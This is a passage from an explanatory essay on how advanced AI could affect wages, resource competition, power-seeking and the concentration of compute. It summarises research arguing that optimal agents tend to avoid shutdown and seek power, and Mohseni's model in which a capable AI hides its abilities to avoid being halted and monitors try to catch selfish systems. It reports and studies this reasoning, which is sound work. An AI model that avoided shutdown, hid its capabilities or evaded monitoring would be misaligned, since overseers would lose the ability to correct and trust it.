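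Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. They add a fixed supply of minerals, which receives 10 per cent of income, to a scenario in which wages would otherwise rise for ever. With this limit, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Some tasks still require people, but the shortage of minerals slows investment so much that automation outpaces it.

### Pay below the cost of living

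Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, takes this argument further. It uses a standard formula for output, Y = A L^a K^b, where L is labour, K is capital, and A is technology. The exponents a and b are each less than 1, so adding more of one input raises output by less each time. AGI that can replace people in every job adds to L, and the wage is what one more worker would add to output.

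Suppose that labour's share of output, a, is 0.6, capital's share, b, is 0.3, and land's share is the remaining 0.1. If AI makes the supply of labour ten times larger and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 per cent, because land is then the only input that has not grown. Technology would then have to become 26 per cent more productive to restore the old wage.

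Barnett thinks technology could improve this quickly for many years, since AI would also do research, but he is pessimistic about the long run. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, adding more AI workers would push wages down even if capital kept pace.

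In an economy that relied on human workers, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and push wages back up to what people needed to survive. AI removes this protection because employers could replace people with machines that cost less to run. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, since it is compatible with any wage, however low. Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his guesses, not results of the formula. The long-run argument is stronger than the 20-year estimate, which depends on how soon AGI arrives and whether technology keeps improving fast enough.

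### Living on something other than wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour. But investment income helps only people who own investments, and ownership of AI may be highly concentrated.

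Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it. If AI makes the economy much larger, sharing them might not require a high tax rate. For example, if output grew from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fell from 60 to 10, a tax of about 5 per cent on the 990 not paid as wages would replace the 50 that workers had lost.

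That income is hard to keep secure when employers no longer need workers. Barnett warns in an earlier essay that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people could live on retirement income from what they owned if everyone, including AI systems, accepted the same law. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) doubts that law would be enough. He argues that people can stay as well off as they were before AI only if AI systems care about them or people keep some leverage.

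Governments could also reserve resources for people, as Smith proposes. Limiting data centres would leave more energy and land for human use and keep compute scarce, which would keep the ceiling on pay higher. In the bookkeeping example, the ceiling might stay at 50 dollars instead of falling to 5. The company would also have to give up every additional use of compute that would earn less than 100 dollars a unit but more than it costs to supply that unit.

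Reserving jobs for people would have a similar effect. Korinek and Suh note that societies may want to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even if machines could do their work. They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government has no reason to intervene until year 14, and its limits reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost everything it could have produced. Taxing the owners of compute would sacrifice far less output, if governments could still collect the tax.

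## The view that the need for resources makes AI a rival

Smith worried that the owners of AI might outbid people for energy and land. An AI with its own goals might want energy and land for itself. On the third view, this would make it a rival even if it bore people no ill will.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would want many of the same things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* explains it with an AI whose desires are completely unknown to us. Whether the AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible or put a company's logo on the moon, it is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its present goals, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Philosophers call this instrumental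 convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means. Bostrom concluded that even an AI that only wanted digits of pi could have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and that people could be both a threat and a resource.

The argument works best for open-ended goals, such as computing digits of pi, which an AI can always advance a little further. Gallow points out that if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would just delay the delivery.

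*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the argument to AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith expects such systems to have an incentive to gain and keep power by default. He writes that they would be trying to defeat any attempt to stop them, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

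Carlsmith also lists ways computers differ from brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can run at two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and copying software is much easier than copying a person. These differences make compute an unusually useful resource for an AI. With twice as many chips, an AI could run twice as many copies of itself, which a person can't do by buying a second computer.

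### What the mathematics proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for idealised agents. Such an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. A reward function scores every state. The agent acts optimally, meaning no other way of acting would earn it a higher score.

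In an invented example, an agent chooses once between switching itself off and staying on. If it stays on, it can settle in any of three other states. It maximizes only its long-run average score, so it will head for the state with the highest score. There are 24 ways to distribute four different scores among the four final states, and "off" gets the highest score in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent scores higher by staying on.

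Turner and colleagues proved a general result about two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its scores favour the larger set as the smaller one. An agent that has been shut down usually can't reach any other outcome, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for the player to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

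They define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. With n states available, its power is n / (n + 1), so going from 10 options to 100 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.99. An agent with random goals has good reason to avoid losing its last few options, but much less reason to add more when it already has many.

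The proof also doesn't establish the claim that matters most for people's energy and land, that optimal agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. The proof assumes that agents act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. It also counts every rearrangement of the scores equally, whereas developers try to choose good goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli remove the assumption of optimal behaviour and extend the result to any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

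### Whether an AI would pursue what would help it

Gallow accepts that resources could be useful to an AI but denies that it would therefore pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An AI would also have to weigh what getting resources would require, the chance of failing, and what else it could be doing.

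To test the thesis, Gallow imagines drawing an AI's desires at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between any two actions, the AI is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. He does find some biases when there are more options or several steps. The AI would tend to preserve its current desires, to choose actions that leave less to chance, and to choose actions that give it more choices later. The last bias fits Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow argues that it differs from a bias towards acquiring resources or power. In one of Turner and colleagues' own examples, a robot keeps its options open by not breaking a vase, and nobody loses anything as a result.

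Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources with few drawbacks and would be more willing to accept them. He answers that a drawback is something the AI doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires.

His own assumption about desires is also open to question. In his random draws, how much the AI likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another, which leaves out nearly all open-ended goals. Take ten outcomes that differ only in how many paperclips exist. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible ranks them from fewest to most, but a random draw would produce that ranking only about once in 3.6 million tries. Gallow's result therefore shows that wanting resources does not follow from intelligence alone, but it has little bearing on an AI that people have trained to earn as much money or do as much research as it can.

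Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even an AI that pursued resources might not pursue them far enough to cause a catastrophe. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept them in exchange for power. Showing that an AI would be slightly misaligned is not enough, because an AI that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

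Known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal are much milder than this, and many involve very simple systems. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand a great deal about human morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do because, as Thorstad notes, an AI that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

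Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a country can seek power and still care somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries. They think the strength of the argument is unsettled.

### How much of the world people would need to keep

An AI could leave people alive but worse off than before it existed, and Mohseni models when this would happen. The model comes from a recent single-author preprint, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Mohseni discloses that he used Claude to help with the mathematics and the writing, and says he reviewed the proofs himself.

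The model has one unit of resources to divide between people and an AI. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff from their share is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI raises s by giving people better technology, so they can reach the baseline with a smaller share. Mohseni calls the share that brings them back to it x_h, and in this formula it is simply 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before.

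People also do work that the AI may need. Let m be the share that people must receive to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get at least m, the AI is fully productive. If they get less, it can produce only a fraction θ, called its independence, of what it could otherwise have produced with the same resources. An AI with θ = 0 can do nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it can achieve with one unit of resources when fully productive.

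### When exchange can leave people better off

Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people and gives them resources only in return for their help. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that is large enough to keep human work going, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the exchange only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ

Capability appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving x < 1 − θ. An AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without people's help, so the largest share it would give up stays the same.

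For people to be better off than before AI, their share must be greater than x_h. It must also be at least m, or the AI gets nothing in return. A share that satisfies all these conditions exists only if

θ < 1 − max(m, x_h)

With s = 5, x_h is 0.2, so exchange can no longer keep people above the baseline once independence reaches 0.8. If independence is 0.9, the AI would give up at most a tenth of the resources, and people's payoff would be no more than about 0.39. With s = 20, x_h falls to 0.05 and the limit rises to 0.95. The limit would be lower if human work took more than a twentieth of the resources to sustain; if m were 0.1, for example, it would be 0.9.

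Mohseni uses this result to answer Smith's argument from comparative advantage. People may always be able to add to an AI's output, but they stay above the baseline only if their contribution is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. If people contribute a tenth of its output and need a fifth of its resources, the AI does better without them.

### Why people could lose even when AI needs them

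Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may make a different one. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's bargaining solution in which the two sides can have unequal bargaining power. The AI might have more power because it is more patient than people, acts faster, or is better at committing itself to a position. As its power approaches the maximum, it gives people only their fallback or enough to keep human work going, whichever is better for them.

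Suppose that the AI depends completely on people, that s is 5, and that keeping human work going takes 5 per cent of the resources. A 5 per cent share gives people a payoff of only 0.22. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half of what they had before AI, their fallback is 0.32, so an AI with very strong bargaining power would offer them just over 0.32. They would accept about 8 per cent of the resources and be half as well off as before AI, even though the AI could produce nothing without them.

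Mohseni solved his model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other and without any care on the AI's part. The two sides reached such a division in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but they show that bargaining power can matter a great deal before AI becomes independent. In his main illustration, where all the AI's advantages grow together, people fall below the baseline when the AI's independence is about 0.34, although a better deal would have been possible until about 0.67.

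People might also get better terms by threatening to harm the AI. Let γ be the output the AI would lose to this harm if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything it could produce with all the resources and people's help. The largest share it would give up then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would give up at most γ, so people who need a fifth of the resources must be able to reduce its output by more than a fifth. Such a deal could protect people, but the AI would still be better off if they did not exist.

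Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI becomes more capable. If people could destroy 30 units of output, that would be 30 per cent of what an AI with a capability of 100 could produce, but only 3 per cent at a capability of 1,000. This assumes that the amount of damage people can do is fixed. If they could disable 30 per cent of an AI's chips, however many it had, the threat would grow with the AI. Whether γ shrinks depends on whether people can maintain such a threat against an AI with an incentive to disarm it.

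People could also use their leverage to halt an AI before it became independent. The commitment problem gives them a reason to do so, since the AI may be unable to promise good terms later, but they would first need to know how capable it was. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems were not too common, a capable AI would hide its abilities whenever it expected to gain more than it lost by hiding them. If continuing were worth 100 to the AI and tests caught 60 per cent of those that hid, it would give up as much as 40 to hide. The same is true of an AI that cares about people, so hiding its abilities would not be evidence that it was misaligned.

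### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it, it will give them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents how much it cares with a number α, which is the weight of people's payoff in the AI's payoff. The AI's own goal gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. The value of α ranges from 0, for an AI that cares nothing for people, to 1, for an AI that cares only about them.

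Giving people x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own goal and gives people the baseline payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if

0.63α > (1 − α)κx_h

so α has to be greater than κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). A more generous share doesn't make this any easier, because each further unit does people less good and costs the AI just as much. With x_h at 0.2, α has to be above about 0.76 when capability is 10, and above about 0.97 when it is 100. These are lower bounds. An AI with almost all the bargaining power would need about 0.85 and 0.98.

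The table shows the lower bound for other values. Its third column assumes that sustaining human work takes no more than x_h.

| Productivity of people's resources (s) | Share people need (x_h) | Independence at which exchange fails | Minimum α at capability 10 | Minimum α at capability 100 | Minimum α at capability 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
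| 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Mohseni relies only on the trend of α approaching 1 as capability grows.

An AI may also learn to care about something that only resembles people's welfare, such as how satisfied they say they are. Suppose an AI's α is 0.8, but only half of the weight it gives people goes to their actual welfare, and the other half goes to something the AI cannot change. Under Mohseni's formula, it will bargain like an AI with an α of about 0.67. In the first row of the table, that drop would take its α from above the minimum at capability 10 to below it.

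Competition among AI systems could make it hard for AI to keep caring for people. Suppose one kind of AI leaves people a fifth of its resources and another leaves them nothing. If each spreads in proportion to what it keeps, the selfish kind takes over unless punishment takes at least a fifth of its resources on average. If monitors caught half of the selfish systems and took 30 per cent of what they had, the average loss would be 15 per cent, which is too little. Catching 80 per cent would raise it to 24 per cent, which is enough. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as the selfish kind spreads. In this example, the selfish kind would die out if it started below about 17 per cent of the population and take over if it started above that.

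### Whether the AI's goals would be insatiable

The demand for near-perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. According to this premise, as AI becomes more capable, another unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to the AI compared with its value to people at the baseline. Instrumental convergence supports part of this, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But the premise also assumes that the value of those resources keeps rising with capability.

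Mohseni's result depends on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. He compared cases in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people serious harm. The typical α required was 0.98 with that premise and 0.51 without it. None of the cases he tested without the premise required near-perfect alignment.

Growth could weaken the premise even if the AI's goals were open-ended. If AI makes people's resources more productive as fast as it becomes more capable, people need a smaller and smaller share. In the table, raising both capability and productivity tenfold, from 10 and 5 to 100 and 50, leaves the minimum α at 0.76. Mohseni replies that there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs. That is plausible for food and living space, but people already live on very little of the solar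 energy that reaches the Earth, so the limit could be a long way off.

Mohseni's AI weighs people's welfare against its own goal, so a large enough gain will always outweigh the harm to people unless α is 1. Thorstad's bank example suggests that this is another weakness, because someone who would not rob a bank for any amount of money doesn't make decisions this way. An AI that treated people's basic resources as off limits would not take them, however capable it became. Mohseni would count such a limit as a form of alignment, so it doesn't contradict his conclusion that people would need alignment. But training an AI to respect a few firm limits might be easier than making it care about people almost as much as they care about themselves.

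### Whether AI would stop needing people

Mohseni also assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. This would happen through AI that can do all the work people do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on them.

Greater productivity also gives people some protection, because it raises the level of independence at which exchange fails. If s grew from 5 to 20 while independence rose from 0.7 to 0.9, people could stay better off than they were before AI throughout that change. The outcome depends on whether productivity or independence rises faster, until the share needed to sustain human work becomes the limit. At full independence, no amount of productivity helps, because a selfish AI gains nothing by leaving people any share.

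Some partnerships in biology have lasted even though the partners are very unequal. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, have survived inside them for a very long time, mostly because the cells still need them. Mohseni points to a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Domesticated animals have survived partly because people control their breeding, and few people would want that arrangement with an AI.

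### Whether AI could simply leave people alone

An AI that needed nothing from people might also have little reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett, who reasons that satisfying people takes few resources if all they want is to consume, so an AI with limited goals could easily leave them enough. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before AI, though the partnership would be over.

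People would be worse off if the AI wanted the same resources they do. Without starting a war, it could raise the price of land and energy beyond what they could pay, as in Smith's exception. The objection is therefore strongest for an AI with limited goals, or one that can get what it wants from places and materials people don't use. It is weakest for an AI with open-ended goals whose cheapest source of energy or land is one people already depend on.

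People may also want to be able to correct an AI, and an AI that only left them alone would not give them that ability. Mohseni considers an AI with a limited goal and nearly all the bargaining power. If people give control half the weight in their payoff, and would use full control to override the AI half the time, the AI's care for people, α, must be at least 0.5 for them to stay above the baseline. If they would override it only a tenth of the time, 0.17 is enough. These figures assume that the AI otherwise gets everything it wants. They rise with the chance that people will use their control, but not with the AI's capability, so an AI must care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

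## The view that leverage goes to the owners of computing power

On this view, the bargain that matters is between people, and the owners of computing power have the stronger position in it. One reason is that an AI that needed people would not need everyone equally. It might depend heavily on the few firms that can make its chips and hardly at all on any one of millions of bookkeepers. The other reason is that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the public will be bargaining with the people who control it.

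### How competing suppliers lose their leverage

Mohseni imagines several identical groups of people, any one of which could supply everything the AI needs from humans. Each group names its terms, and the AI accepts the least demanding. If one group asks for more than its fallback, which is what it would get without a deal, another can win by asking for slightly less. Every group therefore ends up with only its fallback, however much the AI depends on what they supply.

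Two towns competing for one data centre show how this works. In this invented example, a site is worth $100 million to the developer, and hosting the data centre costs a town $10 million. If only one town has a suitable site, and both sides get nothing without a deal, an equal split sets the price at $55 million and gives each side a gain of $45 million. If a second town has an identical site, it can undercut the first by asking for $50 million, and still gain $40 million. The first can then ask for $45 million, and so on until the price reaches $10 million. The developer then keeps the whole gain of $90 million, and the winning town is no better off than the losing one.

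Both towns could even end up worse off than if nobody had proposed the data centre. Suppose it raises electricity bills by 5 in each town wherever it is built, and the host's cost of 10 includes its own higher bills. A town that loses the contest is 5 worse off, so it would rather host the data centre at any price above 5. Competition pushes the price down to 5, and both towns lose 5. This is the case Mohseni has in mind, because he assumes that each group's fallback is worse than what it had before AI.

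A town with a better site can keep some of the gain. If hosting costs one town 10 and the other 30, and bills don't change, the cheaper town can charge almost 30 and gain almost 20. The towns could instead negotiate together, hold out for 55 and split the gain of 45 equally. But the cheaper town, which would get 22.5 from this deal, could gain 40 by secretly offering its site for 50. A third town could also undercut them both.

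Mohseni's result depends on any one group being able to meet the whole demand. If the developer needed both sites, neither town could replace the other. Most workers are easy to replace in this sense, but the leading chip manufacturer is not. The result therefore suggests that controlling compute would protect those who control it, who may be a small part of humanity.

He illustrates this with an elite, 5 per cent of the population, that controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. When independence is 0.5, everyone else is better off than before AI only if the AI's care for people, α, is at least 0.81. The average payoff across the whole population passes the pre-AI baseline at a lower α, 0.73. If α were 0.75, people would therefore be better off on average, but 95 per cent of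 them would be worse off.

These numbers depend on the assumptions that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives everyone the elite's values for both, the rest of the population needs no care from the AI at an independence of 0.5. Competition between suppliers is a good reason to expect most people to bargain from a weaker position, but we can't infer from it how much weaker.

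If AI remains a tool, α measures how much the people who control it care about everyone else.

### Why states and firms might stop investing in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring them money and can threaten their power. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry to compete for scarce engineers. If AI could do the work, states and companies would earn their money from compute, and spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

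Suppose schooling costs a state 100,000 dollars per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 500,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back 150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 200,000, the state gets back 60,000 and loses money on each pupil. The pupil would still keep 140,000 after tax, so a government that answered to its citizens might keep paying for schools. To show that governments would stop, Drago and Laine also have to show that citizens would lose their political power.

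They think this is likely, because people without incomes find it hard to make demands, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have little to fear from a revolt. Countries that taxed AI heavily to support their citizens might also fall behind those that didn't. Companies wouldn't need ordinary people as customers either, because the owners of land, energy and data centres could trade with each other while businesses that served the public shrank.

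### What happened in countries with oil

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries with valuable natural resources often do worse because of them. A government that gets its money from oil does not need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them or make them more productive. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) finds strong evidence for part of this. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Since 1960, no authoritarian country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic. But there is stronger evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive than that it turns democracies into dictatorships. The effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, and researchers disagree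 about what causes it.

Some researchers doubt that oil is the cause. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) argues that lasting differences between countries may have biased the earlier comparisons. Ross gives the example of a poor country that exports much of its oil because its people can't afford to use it. Measuring oil wealth by exports may then make oil appear to cause problems that come with poverty. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found an exception in Latin America, where oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

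Norway is the best-known exception. Drago and Laine report that it gets about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil and has saved over 1.7 trillion dollars in a national fund, more than 300,000 dollars per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and largely honest civil service when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies avoided the harm.

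Even dictatorships have used oil money very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, and point out that a ruler who has kept the peace through welfare spending can later return to repression.

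The comparison with oil is weaker in one respect. By a standard definition, a rentier state's government gets its money directly from foreigners, and only a few people help to produce it. AI companies are mostly private, sell to customers at home and have to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors. A government would have to tax them, which they could resist. In other respects AI could be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could replace the workers, soldiers and officials that oil states still need. The evidence from oil best supports Drago and Laine's fears about countries that are already authoritarian. For established democracies, it suggests that strong institutions can survive, though no democracy has yet had an economy that didn't need its citizens' work.

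### How institutions could drift away from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument beyond public revenue. They think economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because people could vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems could not run without people. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. AI could remove this dependence on people even if nobody planned it and no AI system sought power.

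People could lose influence over the economy even while getting richer. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so companies mostly make what people want. Suppose the economy grew from 100 to 2,000 while the income people had to spend rose from 60 to 100. They could buy two-thirds more, but their spending would direct only 5 per cent of the economy instead of 60. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI's demand for land and energy then doubled the price of what people needed, they would be worse off than at the start and could eventually struggle to meet basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

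Competition would make the change hard to stop. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose to a faster one, and a country that limited AI in its army or civil service could fall behind its rivals. Companies that profited from replacing people could also use some of their profits to change laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

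Their argument also raises a problem for the fourth view. If owners let AI systems make their investments and run their companies because human decisions are too slow, they might still legally own the compute but lose control over what it does. Owners have leverage only while they can direct the AI or credibly threaten to switch it off.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers and officials, institutions would still need people. Another reason for doubt is that many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. This is weaker evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's work, because today's pensions come from the taxes of workers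 who expect to retire themselves.

### Who is paying for the compute

A few companies are now spending enough on compute for these arguments to matter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over 210 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table shows how their spending forecasts for the whole year have changed.

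| Company | January forecast for 2026 (billions of dollars) | October forecast for 2026 (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | At least 640 | 720–740 |

According to the IEA, five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. This spending is only a rough guide to who holds the AI chips, because it also pays for buildings, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. But it helps these companies get chips before others do. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that four of them order Nvidia chips years ahead, while some AI companies, such as Anthropic, have run short of compute.

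Owning compute gives a company leverage over AI developers that have to rent it. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described how OpenAI had received cheap computing from Microsoft in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue, then 20 per cent. The institute argues that cloud companies gain whichever developer wins. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if AI becomes more efficient, they can provide AI at lower cost. OpenAI had some leverage too, because its board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

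The owners of computing power also depend on suppliers and lenders. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by 5 billion dollars in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The IEA says data centres now cost too much for companies to pay for from their own funds alone. According to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report from LaC News24, five large companies issued 218 billion dollars of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The report also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach 1,163 billion dollars in 2027, leaving the companies about 163 billion short of cash. Lenders could then slow data centre construction by refusing to lend or by charging more.

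### How much governments depend on AI companies

Spending on this scale gives governments reason to worry about the effects of a sudden halt. The IEA's figures imply that the largest technology companies will spend at least 300 billion dollars more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 1 per cent of annual US output of roughly 30 trillion dollars. The increase directly adds less than that to US growth, because the companies import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad. But the US economy usually grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year, so a sudden halt would be noticeable even without its effects on share prices and suppliers.

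Public revenue depends on AI much less. Drago and Laine report that taxes on companies in all industries provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. AI companies pay only part of those taxes, although their employees and shareholders pay tax too. Drago and Laine suggest watching this share, because a government that came to rely on AI companies as oil states rely on oil would have less reason to invest in its people. By this measure, most rich countries are still far from an intelligence curse.

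A company can influence a government without threatening it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a few large buyers of electricity can shape a region's plans while remaining free to build elsewhere. In Georgia, utility planners have linked data-centre growth to new power plants and to keeping coal and gas plants available. In London, limited electricity capacity has delayed housing in areas where data centres compete for grid connections. In both places companies affected what the government could do, but neither case shows a company threatening to withhold compute or investment to change a policy.

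There is also evidence that governments have leverage over the owners of computing power. The AI Now Institute describes the large technology companies as giving in to the Trump administration's political demands. It cites a phone call in which President Trump complained to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that the company had considered showing customers how much tariffs added to prices. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres has a lot to lose from a hostile government that controls permits, tariffs and public contracts.

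Companies could gain a different kind of leverage if governments and public services came to rely on their systems. Marciniak calls this private governance, because a company's terms of service can work like public rules for people who have no practical alternative. He thinks the risk is greatest when a service is essential, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them. Universities already face a version of this problem, because many need cloud companies' computing credits to study advanced AI and so may depend on the companies whose claims they are supposed to check.

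### What could spread the leverage more widely

Competition between companies would help governments and customers. If two cloud companies can each provide a service worth 100 to a government at a cost of 10, they will bid the price down towards 10. But Marciniak warns that models from different companies may run on the same cloud or the same chips, so a customer may have fewer alternatives than it appears to have. Switching is also expensive once a customer's staff, data and software depend on one provider.

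Competition would do less for workers. Mohseni finds that if several AIs compete for people's help, people can get the full value of what they add. But as the AIs need people less, that value falls towards zero, however many AIs are bidding. Competition can also speed up the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because companies under more pressure have more reason to replace people.

Taxes could give the public a share of the income from compute, but countries that compete for data centres may undercut each other, as towns do. Countries could agree on a minimum tax, much as towns could form a coalition, but each would be tempted to undercut the others. A government has more leverage after construction, because a company can't move a finished building. But the chips need replacing within several years, and a company that expects taxes to rise can send the new ones elsewhere or refuse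 to build in the first place.

Publicly owned compute would let governments and universities test AI systems without asking the companies for access. Marciniak argues that researchers need enough capacity to check claims and develop alternatives, which is a much smaller goal than matching the companies' capacity. A government would need about 73 billion dollars a year to spend even a tenth as much as the four largest spenders. A smaller public system could make companies easier to scrutinise, but it could not replace them if they withdrew their services.

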